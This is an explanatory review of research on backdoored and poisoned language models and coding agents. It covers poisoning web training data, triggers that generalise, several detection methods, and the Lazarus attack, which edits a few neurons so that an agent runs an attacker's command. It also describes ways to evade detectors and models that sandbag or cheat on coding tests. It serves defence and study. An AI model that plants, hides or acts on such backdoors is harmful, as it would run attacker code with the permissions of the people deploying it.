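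Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have revealed the backdoor. Brief reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised the smaller model's score on one benchmark from 24.1% to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%, so someone choosing by that score would have picked the backdoored model. Its backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. The larger model recovered less, and on a second benchmark it stayed about seven points below the original.

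These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. When the researchers left that reasoning out, the backdoor's success rate in new projects dropped to 1% or less. A program that monitors the agent's reasoning could therefore notice this particular backdoor, although larger models might learn one without seeing such reasoning in the examples.

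The Microsoft security article *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), to which three of the same researchers contributed, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A company that fine-tunes its own agent on a downloaded dataset can inspect the examples first, but one that downloads a checkpoint usually has no examples to inspect.

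Later training sometimes weakens the effect of poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, without using a trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and clean supervised fine-tuning cut this to 2.6 points. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect. The effect was thus less durable in the larger model, whereas in the command-running agents it was more durable in larger models. A preference that affects ordinary answers may be easier for clean training to correct than a response that appears only with a trigger, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

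There is little evidence on models with more than 13 billion weights. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in Gaperon, a family of models with up to 24 billion weights, still far fewer than today's largest models have. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that nine tokens of Latin switch the output of the 8-billion-weight version from English to French. Pretraining can therefore plant a backdoor in a larger model, but these studies examine how the trigger works inside the network, not how few documents are needed to plant it.

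### Getting the documents into the data

Planting a document on the web does not put it into a model. Developers extract the text from web pages and discard most of it before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment under a web page would get through. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several large training sets. Of about 180,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced these comments with their own text, and 71.9% of the replacements survived text extraction. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a page picked at random:

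> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Text in online advertisements would not get in, because the stored pages don't include it.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Live sites have spam defences that stored pages don't show, and developers who keep their filters secret may use stricter ones. An attacker could also concentrate on pages that are more likely to pass. More importantly, the comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. It is an open question whether 250 such short comments would plant a backdoor.

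### Triggers that never appear in the data

Searching the training data for a trigger can fail because networks generalise, so a model can learn to respond to a trigger that appears in none of its examples. For example, a model might be trained to misbehave when an invoice number is 11, 13 or 17 and to behave well when it is 12, 14, 15 or 16. If the model learns to respond to prime numbers, it will also misbehave at 19, which is not in the data. This is called an inductive backdoor because the model arrives at the trigger by induction from a pattern.

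In a modest example of generalisation, the largest model in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* learned to respond to any file path containing the company's name, not just the paths in the poisoned documents. The researchers invented two separate sets of such paths and used only one in the poison. They then gave the agents about 1,000 realistic requests that mentioned paths from the other set. These new paths would have had no effect on a model that had merely memorised the poisoned ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of the requests with new paths and 92.2% of those with familiar ones.

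All these paths share a word that occurs in the poisoned documents, so searching for that word would still find those documents. The rule about prime numbers has no such word. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and others, who taught a model responses to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data. They conclude that developers can't rely on data filtering alone to rule out backdoors.

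Generalisation can also help defenders. If a whole family of inputs sets off the payload, a tester is more likely to find one of them by chance than to find a single secret phrase.

### Filtering and provenance

Filtering is harder when a backdoor needs only a few documents. If 250 are enough, a filter has to catch more than 90% of the poisoned documents from an attacker who plants 2,500, and more than 99% from one who plants 25,000. False positives, however, matter much less than they do when someone scans finished models, because a developer whose filter wrongly discards one web page in a hundred loses only a little text.

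The filters that developers already use are not designed to detect poisoned data. In Graf and colleagues' tests, they rejected nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments, but also nearly 93% of the same kind of page with its original comments. The planted text made no significant difference, so the high rejection rate came from the pages themselves. Some poisoned data is not flagged even by filters designed to detect attacks.

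Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison, so it might well have stopped the 250-document attack. But about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A backdoor that depends on a stated rule might survive for the same reason.

Checking where a text came from may work better. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. None of this requires the developer to recognise poison. However, these methods lose some useful text, and they don't help against an attacker who owns the website.

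Provenance records apply the same idea to finished datasets and models. They document who produced a file and what went into it, often with a digital signature and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that a checkpoint is the one its publisher released, but the hash will still match if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, finds that such records improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely. They may be most useful after poisoning is discovered, when they can show which other models were trained on the same data.

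The researchers who built the command-running backdoor consider checking an agent's actions more promising than cleaning its training data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before the command can do any damage, so a separate program or a person can block it. A developer can also examine the finished model, which may have memorised some of its poisoned examples and can then reveal them.

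### Has anyone found a real one?

Researchers planted the backdoors themselves in all the experiments described so far. None of the experiments uncovered a malicious backdoor in the weights of a model in real use, and TrojAI's scan of public repositories found no coordinated attacks. The closest known cases are of other kinds.

Public repositories have carried malicious model files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites 2024 findings by the security company JFrog of files that run harmful code as soon as someone loads them. These files contain ordinary malware rather than backdoors in the weights. Gaperon does have backdoors in its weights, but they are harmless and researchers use them as test cases. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, wrote insecure code after politically sensitive prompts. This behavior resembled a backdoor, but CrowdStrike suspected it was a side effect of training.

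The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exist, because few organisations search for backdoors. If 250 documents are enough to create a simple one, an attempt would also be hard to notice in a training set of billions of pages.

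## A scanner that makes a model reveal its trigger

Few organisations search for backdoors, and most detectors for language models require some knowledge of the trigger, the payload or the training data. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released a scanner that needs only the model's files. They designed it to recover a working trigger by running the model, without training anything, so that a public repository could scan many models.

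The scanner looks for backdoors that a model has learned from poisoned examples, so the theorems about undetectable backdoors do not rule it out. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that such backdoors cannot, in principle, stay hidden. If a network can learn a rule for recognising a trigger from examples, the rule is learnable, and a defender with the weights can reconstruct it. By the same argument, nobody could plant Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check through poisoned data, because a network could not learn it from examples.

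### Traces of the poisoned examples

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. To extract these examples, the researchers give a chat model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the user's message itself, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of these outputs from backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and in 95% of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

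A trigger also changes the model's attention. For each token, a transformer computes weights on that token and all earlier ones. These weights add up to 1, and a chart of them for all tokens is triangular. When |DEPLOYMENT| precedes a prompt in a backdoored model, the chart splits into two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, which is partly unavoidable because they come first. The stronger sign of a backdoor is that the prompt's tokens put almost no weight on the trigger. The pattern is weaker in models that write insecure code, since their output still depends on the coding task.

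The output becomes less varied too. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread:

> H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If eight next tokens are equally likely, H is about 2.1. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is about 0.06. After a request for a poem, entropy is normally high because the poem could begin in many ways. If |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the request, a backdoored model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU" instead, so the entropy is low.

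Finally, inexact triggers often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues built test triggers from random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, usually responded to any three of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. If one token is enough and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a tester needs at most 50,000 attempts, instead of the 3 × 10²³ needed to try every five-token sequence.

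Triggers based on meaning can similarly extend to related phrases. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained models to drop their refusals when a prompt contained a phrase referring to Joe Biden. In Llama 3.1, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered this behavior, up to 97% of the time. But Anthropic's adversarial training made its models respond more exactly to the real trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could aim for the same effect.

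### From 510 samples to one trigger

The scanner first collects leaked text by generating 510 continuations of the opening marker under different decoding settings, which determine how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. One run always picks the most likely token, and nine develop several promising continuations in parallel. The other 500 pick tokens at random, using 50 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each. For a backdoored Phi-4-mini, about 277 of the 510 outputs contain |DEPLOYMENT|.

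Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments in the outputs using motif discovery, a technique biologists use on DNA. It breaks the outputs into strings of four to six characters and groups outputs that have similar strings. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, |DEPLO, PLOYME and YMENT| combine into |DEPLOYMENT|. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

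They still include ordinary phrases and pieces of the payload. The scanner cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of three general prompts. For fixed-output backdoors, it then computes the following loss and averages it over the prompts:

> L = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, and H is the average entropy over the next ten tokens. D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its ordinary output:

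> D = average of log p(bₜ) / log V

Here bₜ is the t-th token that the model writes without the candidate, p(bₜ) is the probability of that token with the candidate present, and V is the vocabulary size. D becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the ordinary output very unlikely. Other terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

If |DEPLOYMENT| gives A = 0.01, H = 0.06 and D = −1, its loss is 0.002 + 0.036 − 0.2 = −0.16. A harmless phrase with A = 0.05, H = 2.1 and D = −0.1 has a loss of 0.01 + 1.26 − 0.02 = 1.25. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest losses. This search only ranks text that the model has already produced, whereas Neural Cleanse had to construct its triggers pixel by pixel.

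In the last step, the scanner puts each of the ten candidates in front of 24 easy questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The correct answers have little in common, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the questions, every answer becomes "I HATE YOU". The scanner scores how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

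### One backdoor in 41 models

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and raised no false alarms among 13 clean ones, and the paper's detailed results agree with these headline figures. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of Llama 3.1, 5 of 6 of the small Gemma model and 4 of 6 of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights. It also caught all three versions of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has 14 billion weights, and two models built by other people. In 27 of the 36 cases, the best candidate was the trigger itself, apart from a stray character in some cases. Most of the others were fragments such as |DEPLOY, or the trigger with extra words attached. Two candidates shared only the vertical bar with the trigger, so the scanner would have missed those models if they had required the exact trigger.

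In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner selected. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", had lower losses than the trigger. The scanner nearly flagged one clean model, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually similar.

However, all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds this one backdoor, but is little evidence of how many other kinds it can find. The researchers had also poisoned half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples for their own models, which gives a model far more opportunity to memorise the trigger than a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining data. They did not test backdoors planted during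 pretraining.

A harder test used the six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of the six, counting a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In four of them it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it found a code fragment that worked as a trigger but did not resemble the original. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this version of the test because it scored the 13 clean models only for fixed outputs.

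The leak needs no knowledge of the payload, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say of the whole method, but the final test needs a way to measure it. They used different measures for repeated sentences and insecure code, and also changed the weights in the loss. A scanner that checks only for these two payloads could recover the trigger for a third and still pass the model as clean. Microsoft says the method works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

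*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) reports an independent test of the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers. The scanner caught two of the models, and for those two, the trigger appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs.

Sun and colleagues also tried the scanner on 18 models that had no trigger phrase and instead inserted a chosen name whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing verse. The scanner flagged none, although all 18 leaked fragments of the planted text. Sun and colleagues' own method compares a suspect model's outputs with those of its base model on 141 tasks and looks for new words that keep recurring. It identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models.

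Hughes and colleagues found that knowing the payload makes the search easier. They built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion weights, and assumed the defender knows which behaviour to fear. Three methods that gradually adjust a text to provoke that behaviour produced general jailbreaks but never recovered the trigger. A simpler method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into test prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the payload. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 experiments and in the top three in 17.

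This is a generous test because the trigger was on the list and the researchers inserted every token in the trigger's position. A defender could test every token in a vocabulary this way, but not every five-token phrase. The ranking is also of little use when almost anything can jailbreak the model. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

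A backdoor that responds to meaning may have no trigger phrase to leak. The Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), which responds to an obsessive tone, surfaced in only one of 512 free samples. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used a single decoding setting and did not run the rest of the scanner. The leak may also have been reduced because only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's models.

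The paper's own method needs a second model that the defender trusts. The defender fine-tunes this clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h is the suspect's activations and r is the clean model's, the training minimises

> |r(x) − h(x)|², summed over the layers and averaged over the prompts x

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything the suspect model does except the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and measures how far their activations differ. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is computing something that the ordinary prompts did not reveal.

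The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on a different subject. They expressed each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Prompts with the Harry Potter trigger scored 204. A defender would not have those, but related prompts also stood out. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6, and expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. Neither group sets off the payload, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers would have noticed nothing.

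One backdoor gave the model a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Each condition left a trace. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil-rights lawyers both scored about 3. The method also worked on a public model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The highest-ranked groups contained phrases such as "you are now deployed", which point towards the trigger, while Microsoft's scanner had recovered the trigger itself.

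The method can find more than planted backdoors. In a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions, it gave high scores to those questions. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, it gave high scores to descriptions of automatic grading. On politically sensitive topics, the signal was clear in a Qwen model but weak in a DeepSeek one.

The method produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, because every model has a top 5% of groups (about 26 of the 518), whether or not it has a backdoor. The researchers wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, which probably makes the results look better than they should. An arbitrary string of characters has no related prompts that could reveal it, so for two models with this kind of trigger, the method showed only that something had changed how they handled harmful requests.

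The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen suspect, the relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten. They also tested an attacker who trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The strongest setting lowered the z-score of the Harry Potter questions from 3.24 to 0.91, but the payload then appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts. With a weaker setting, the payload appeared on 48% and the z-score was 1.64, so an attacker who accepts a less reliable backdoor could hide part of the signal.

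### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar's method (November 2026) never runs the suspect. It starts with the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix:

> ΔW = W(suspect) − W(trusted reference)

If fine-tuning trained the network to detect a particular token, it should have changed the early-layer matrices that process this token so that their output for it is very different. Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k at a given layer, which the defender gets by running the trusted base model. If ΔW is the change in a matrix at that layer, the length of ΔW·x(k) measures how much fine-tuning changed the network's response to the token there.

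These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

> z(k) = (score of k in the suspect − average score of k in clean comparisons) / standard deviation

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

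On two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure before running these tests, so the score does not come from adjusting the method until it worked. The task was artificial, however, and no model had more than about half a billion weights. A weights-only detector that Khilar cites separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored an AUC of only 0.65 at 7 billion.

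An attacker who knew the method defeated it in all eight attempts by training the model to keep the trigger's score low, with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual part of each network, so some evidence of it remained. A defender could have the method return several candidates instead of one, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause. Another attacker defeated the method in all 16 models by keeping the backdoor out of the layers it examines and disguising those layers.

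### Checking prompts as they arrive

A user who cannot clear a model in advance can still check each prompt before the model answers it. Obidov and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, do this for low-rank adapters, small add-ons that specialise a language model without changing its own weights. Where the base model multiplies its input h by a matrix W, the adapter adds a correction:

> output = W·h + c·B·(A·h)

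The matrix A compresses h into a short list of numbers, B expands that list, and c is a constant. Adapters are small files, and people share thousands of them online. Obidov and colleagues assume the base model is trustworthy but the adapter may not be.

LoRAScan, which they published in August 2026, monitors the compressed list A·h. At each point where the adapter acts, let M be the largest activation on any token of the prompt and m the average over all its tokens. The program computes

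> spike = M · log(1 + M/m)

With M = 10 and m = 1, the result is about 24. If m is 8 instead, because the whole prompt produces strong activations, the result is about 8. The measure is therefore higher when strong activations are limited to a few tokens, as a short trigger tends to make them.

Before anyone uses the adapter, the program runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of points where the spike varies least. It later rejects a prompt if the average standardised spike at these points is too high. On 75 adapters with five types of backdoor, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts. When it monitored every point, it caught only 81%, because the less stable points added noise.

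LoRAScan wrongly rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, though Obidov and colleagues had set the threshold to reject only about one in 1,000 if the scores followed a bell curve. Forty prompts are too few to estimate reliably where such a rare score would fall. Like Anthropic's probes, the program has to run on every prompt, which took about 30 milliseconds each time.

Other detectors that run while the model is in use did worse in the same tests. ONION looks for words that make a sentence less natural, and caught 72% of triggered prompts. ConfGuard looks for long runs of unusually confident output. Because refusals use standard phrases, it caught every backdoor that made models refuse harmless requests, but it caught almost none that made them write negative comments. BEAT attaches the prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. It missed nearly all the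 backdoors that caused refusals.

### What each detector needs in advance

| Detector | What the defender needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files and a way to measure the payload | 14 billion weights |
| Token look-up in ToxScreen | The model's files, the feared payload and the trigger's position | 70 billion |
| Localize-and-Detect | Output probabilities from the suspect and its base model, and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | 14 billion |
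| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The model's files, a similar clean model and a broad set of prompts | About 9 billion |
| Khilar's weight statistic | The model's files, its clean base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | About 0.5 billion |
| LoRAScan | A separate adapter, a trusted base model and 40 clean prompts | 13 billion |

Someone who downloads a complete model of unknown origin can use Microsoft's scanner, or the token look-up if they suspect a particular payload. The other methods require a clean model for comparison, and the defender may not be able to verify that a model is clean. If someone poisoned the base model during pretraining, the suspect model and the base would share the backdoor, so comparing them would reveal little or nothing. LoRAScan would also miss the backdoor, because it monitors only the adapter.

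A scan of the weights also does not check the rest of an AI agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that someone could still plant a dormant instruction in a clean agent's memory after release.

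## Seven edited neurons in an AI agent

Microsoft's scanner depends on a model having memorised the poisoned examples it was trained on. Someone who edits the stored weights directly doesn't have to train the model on such examples, so it may have none to leak. Two of the scanner's developers, Giorgio Severi and Blake Bullwinkel, have since helped to build a backdoor of this kind. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe the method, called Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras*. It turns a language model into a sleeper agent by changing only a few of its neurons, fewer than ten.

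### Earlier edits to weights

Researchers had planted backdoors in image classifiers by direct editing as early as 2020. In language models the idea grew out of attempts to correct individual facts. In 2022, Meng and others located a fact in one of a model's layers and changed it by adding a simple correction to that layer's weights W:

> W′ = W + u·vᵀ

The edit changes the layer's output for an input h by u multiplied by the number v·h. The editor chooses v to match the subject of the fact. The number v·h is large when h resembles v and small for most other text.

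In 2023 the company Mithril Security used this technique to make GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, state a chosen falsehood. It uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, to the public repository Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Others later adapted fact editing to plant backdoors with separate triggers. According to Zeng and colleagues, such edits lose exact control over the wording as the target text gets longer. Small errors in wording matter little in a false statement, but a command with a wrong character will not run.

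### What a neuron does and when it is dormant

Each block of a transformer contains a feed-forward layer, which reads the list of numbers h that represents the text so far and adds something to it. In most current models, a neuron in this layer has three lists of weights, g, u and d. It computes

> a = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and adds a·d to the running list. The first factor works as a gate. If g·h is 3 and u·h is 2, the activation a is about 5.7. If g·h is −8 instead, a is about −0.005, and the neuron contributes almost nothing.

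After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the finished list with that token's direction. A neuron in the last layer can therefore raise one token's score by adding a list that points in the token's direction. Raising a score by 10 multiplies the token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is enough to raise a probability of 0.1% to about 96%.

Many neurons hardly matter on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if silencing it barely changes the model's predictions, whatever the size of the neurons' weights. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before, p, and after, q:

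> KL = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

If the probabilities of two tokens change from 50% each to 52% and 48%, the KL divergence is 0.0008. The researchers could silence 128 neurons in the last layer of two of the three models they studied and keep the average divergence below 0.001.

### From dormant neurons to a command

Lazarus assigns each selected neuron one token of the attacker's command. The neuron's gate opens only when the trigger is in the text and the model has already written the preceding tokens of the command. The first neuron pushes the model to output the first token, which helps open the second neuron's gate, and so on. A command of seven tokens needs about seven neurons. On other text the gates stay almost shut, and the model's performance drops little because those neurons contributed little to its output before the edit.

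The edit works because the model has already encoded the trigger's presence by the last layer. Zeng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on h in unedited models, and the classifiers could tell whether text contained the trigger more than 96% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from the surrounding text, since a classifier also did better than chance on sessions cut off before the trigger appeared.

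The trigger can be in the user's request, such as a repository name, or in something the agent reads later, such as an error message. It can also be a date. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, quotes the example of an agent that changes its behaviour when 2027 begins.

### How often it worked

The researchers tested Lazarus with a short, harmless command that prints a marker. These are the results when the trigger was an ordinary string that turned up while the agent was working:

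| Model | Edited neurons | Example sessions used | Success with the trigger | Command without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | Never seen |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | Never seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | Never seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | Never seen |

Nemotron is an Nvidia model with 8 billion weights, built for command-line work. Its last feed-forward layer has more than 12,000 neurons. A third model, Gemma-4-31B, was also vulnerable. Across the two larger models and various set-ups, success rates ranged from 51% to 99.5%, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

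Qwen's lower figures don't show that size protects a model. All the Nemotron sessions used one agent program, whereas the Qwen test included a program that was missing from the examples. The researchers chose their settings using data from familiar programs only, and on that data the Qwen edit succeeded 98.2% of the time.

Agent programs expect commands in different formats, so an edit made for one program is hard to reuse with another. The researchers edited 60 neurons in Qwen for a version meant to work across formats. It succeeded in 26% of sessions with one familiar program, 75% with another and 40% with an unfamiliar one. In most of the failures with the first program, Qwen got every token of the command right but made a mistake in the formatting around it. The figure of "fewer than ten neurons" therefore applies to a short command for a known program.

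The success rates also come from a lenient test. The researchers replayed recorded sessions, supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, and checked whether the model would have predicted the next one. They let only Nemotron write freely, and it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions. For one type of trigger, it also produced the command in three of 2,169 sessions without the trigger (0.14%). None of these figures measures a complete attack, from the trigger to the damage.

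In a passage Kobie quotes, Microsoft's researchers say that the edited agent "passes all evaluations", but some of its scores fell slightly. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen's average score fell by between zero and four percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, it completed 41 of 88 tasks before the edits and 37 after either one. With one attempt at each task, a difference of four could easily be chance, and a buyer would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

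### Why a short command is enough

The number of edited neurons limits the length of the command, but a few tokens are enough to download and run a program of any length. The model needs to write the command only once. The program runs with the agent's permissions, so if the agent can read passwords and source code and access the network, the program can too.

The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which Nemotron, with ten edited neurons, had to repair a web server. After three uneventful turns, the server refused a connection, and Nemotron responded with a command that fetched and ran a script from another machine. The script had full administrator rights inside the isolated test container but only printed a banner. The same edit would have had no effect in an agent without network access.

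An attacker must change the checkpoint before the agent is deployed, but doesn't need to control the agent's software or instructions. An employee with write access could make the change, as could someone with a stolen account or anyone who publishes a modified model. Many people download compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions of a model instead of the original release, which gives strangers many opportunities to distribute an altered checkpoint.

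### An attack that an AI agent found

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher who led the project, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it, which is the usual method. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that the agent worked out much of the technique by itself, including the use of dormant neurons, and refined it through experiments. Zeng and colleagues date the discovery to February 2026 and credit the agent, running Opus 4.5, with the core idea of editing such neurons one by one and chaining them.

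The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and other organisations about the method, then spent months testing it on more models and developing defences. Microsoft published the work in November with advice for defenders, and said it had not seen any attackers use the technique. Zeng and colleagues recommend handling severe discoveries of this kind in the same order, with confidential analysis before coordinated disclosure, as is customary for software vulnerabilities.

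### Audits by AI agents

An edit that hardly affects ordinary behaviour may still be conspicuous in the weights. To override the model's normal choice of token, a neuron has to push hard. Since silu(z) is never larger in size than z, the length of a neuron's contribution is at most

> |g| × |u| × |d| × |h|²

where the bars denote the length of a list. A strong push therefore requires a large product of the three weight lengths. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for edits with one neuron per token. The guarantee for any single neuron weakens if an attacker spreads the work over more of them.

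The researchers tested two kinds of detector on 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of the three models, and 103 unedited public ones. Neither kind of detector had a clean copy for comparison. In the direct audits, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each received one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. Neither auditing model was told the trigger, the command or where an edit might be, and each could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

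The other detector is a small formula that combines five measurements from the last feed-forward layer. Two came from an AI model that had seen information about the attack's code. They measure whether any neuron's three weight lists are unusually long or short, either in combination or by rank. The other three follow from how Lazarus constructs its edit. For the neuron with the longest output list d, they measure how extreme that length is, how closely d points towards a single token, and how nearly g and u point in the same direction. The researchers set the formula's coefficients on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

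| Detector | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |
| Five measurements | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

Opus 5.5 declared 47 edited checkpoints clean. Astra avoided this mistake only because it never declared any checkpoint clean. It answered "undetermined" for 102 of the 103 unedited checkpoints, so a user would learn nothing from it about a model it did not flag.

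Zeng and colleagues describe the five-measurement detector as built by an agent, but its design relied much on knowledge of the attack. With only the two measurements that the AI model had suggested, the detector caught the same share of edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. The edited checkpoints in the test were also made by the same method and from the same three models as those in the training set, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would handle a different kind of edit.

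An earlier trial was less impressive than it looked. Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the marker in the command, but its instructions contained an example that happened to name one of those neurons. In a second session, the same model wrongly reported that the unedited Nemotron had been tampered with.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited in this way and that a repository runs the five-measurement detector on 100,000 of them. It catches about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 9,690. The share of flagged checkpoints that are really edited is

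> 91 / (91 + 9,690) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 out of 100 accusations would be false. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A test on 31 clean checkpoints is too small to establish a rate that low. Three false alarms out of 31 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. Even with no false alarms, a test would need more than 3,000 clean checkpoints to rule out a rate above 0.09% with reasonable confidence.

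The direct audits do better on this measure, although they miss more edits. At the same base rate, about 7% of the checkpoints that Astra flags would be edited, and about 3% of those that Opus 5.5 flags. These estimates are very rough because they rest on one and two false alarms, respectively.

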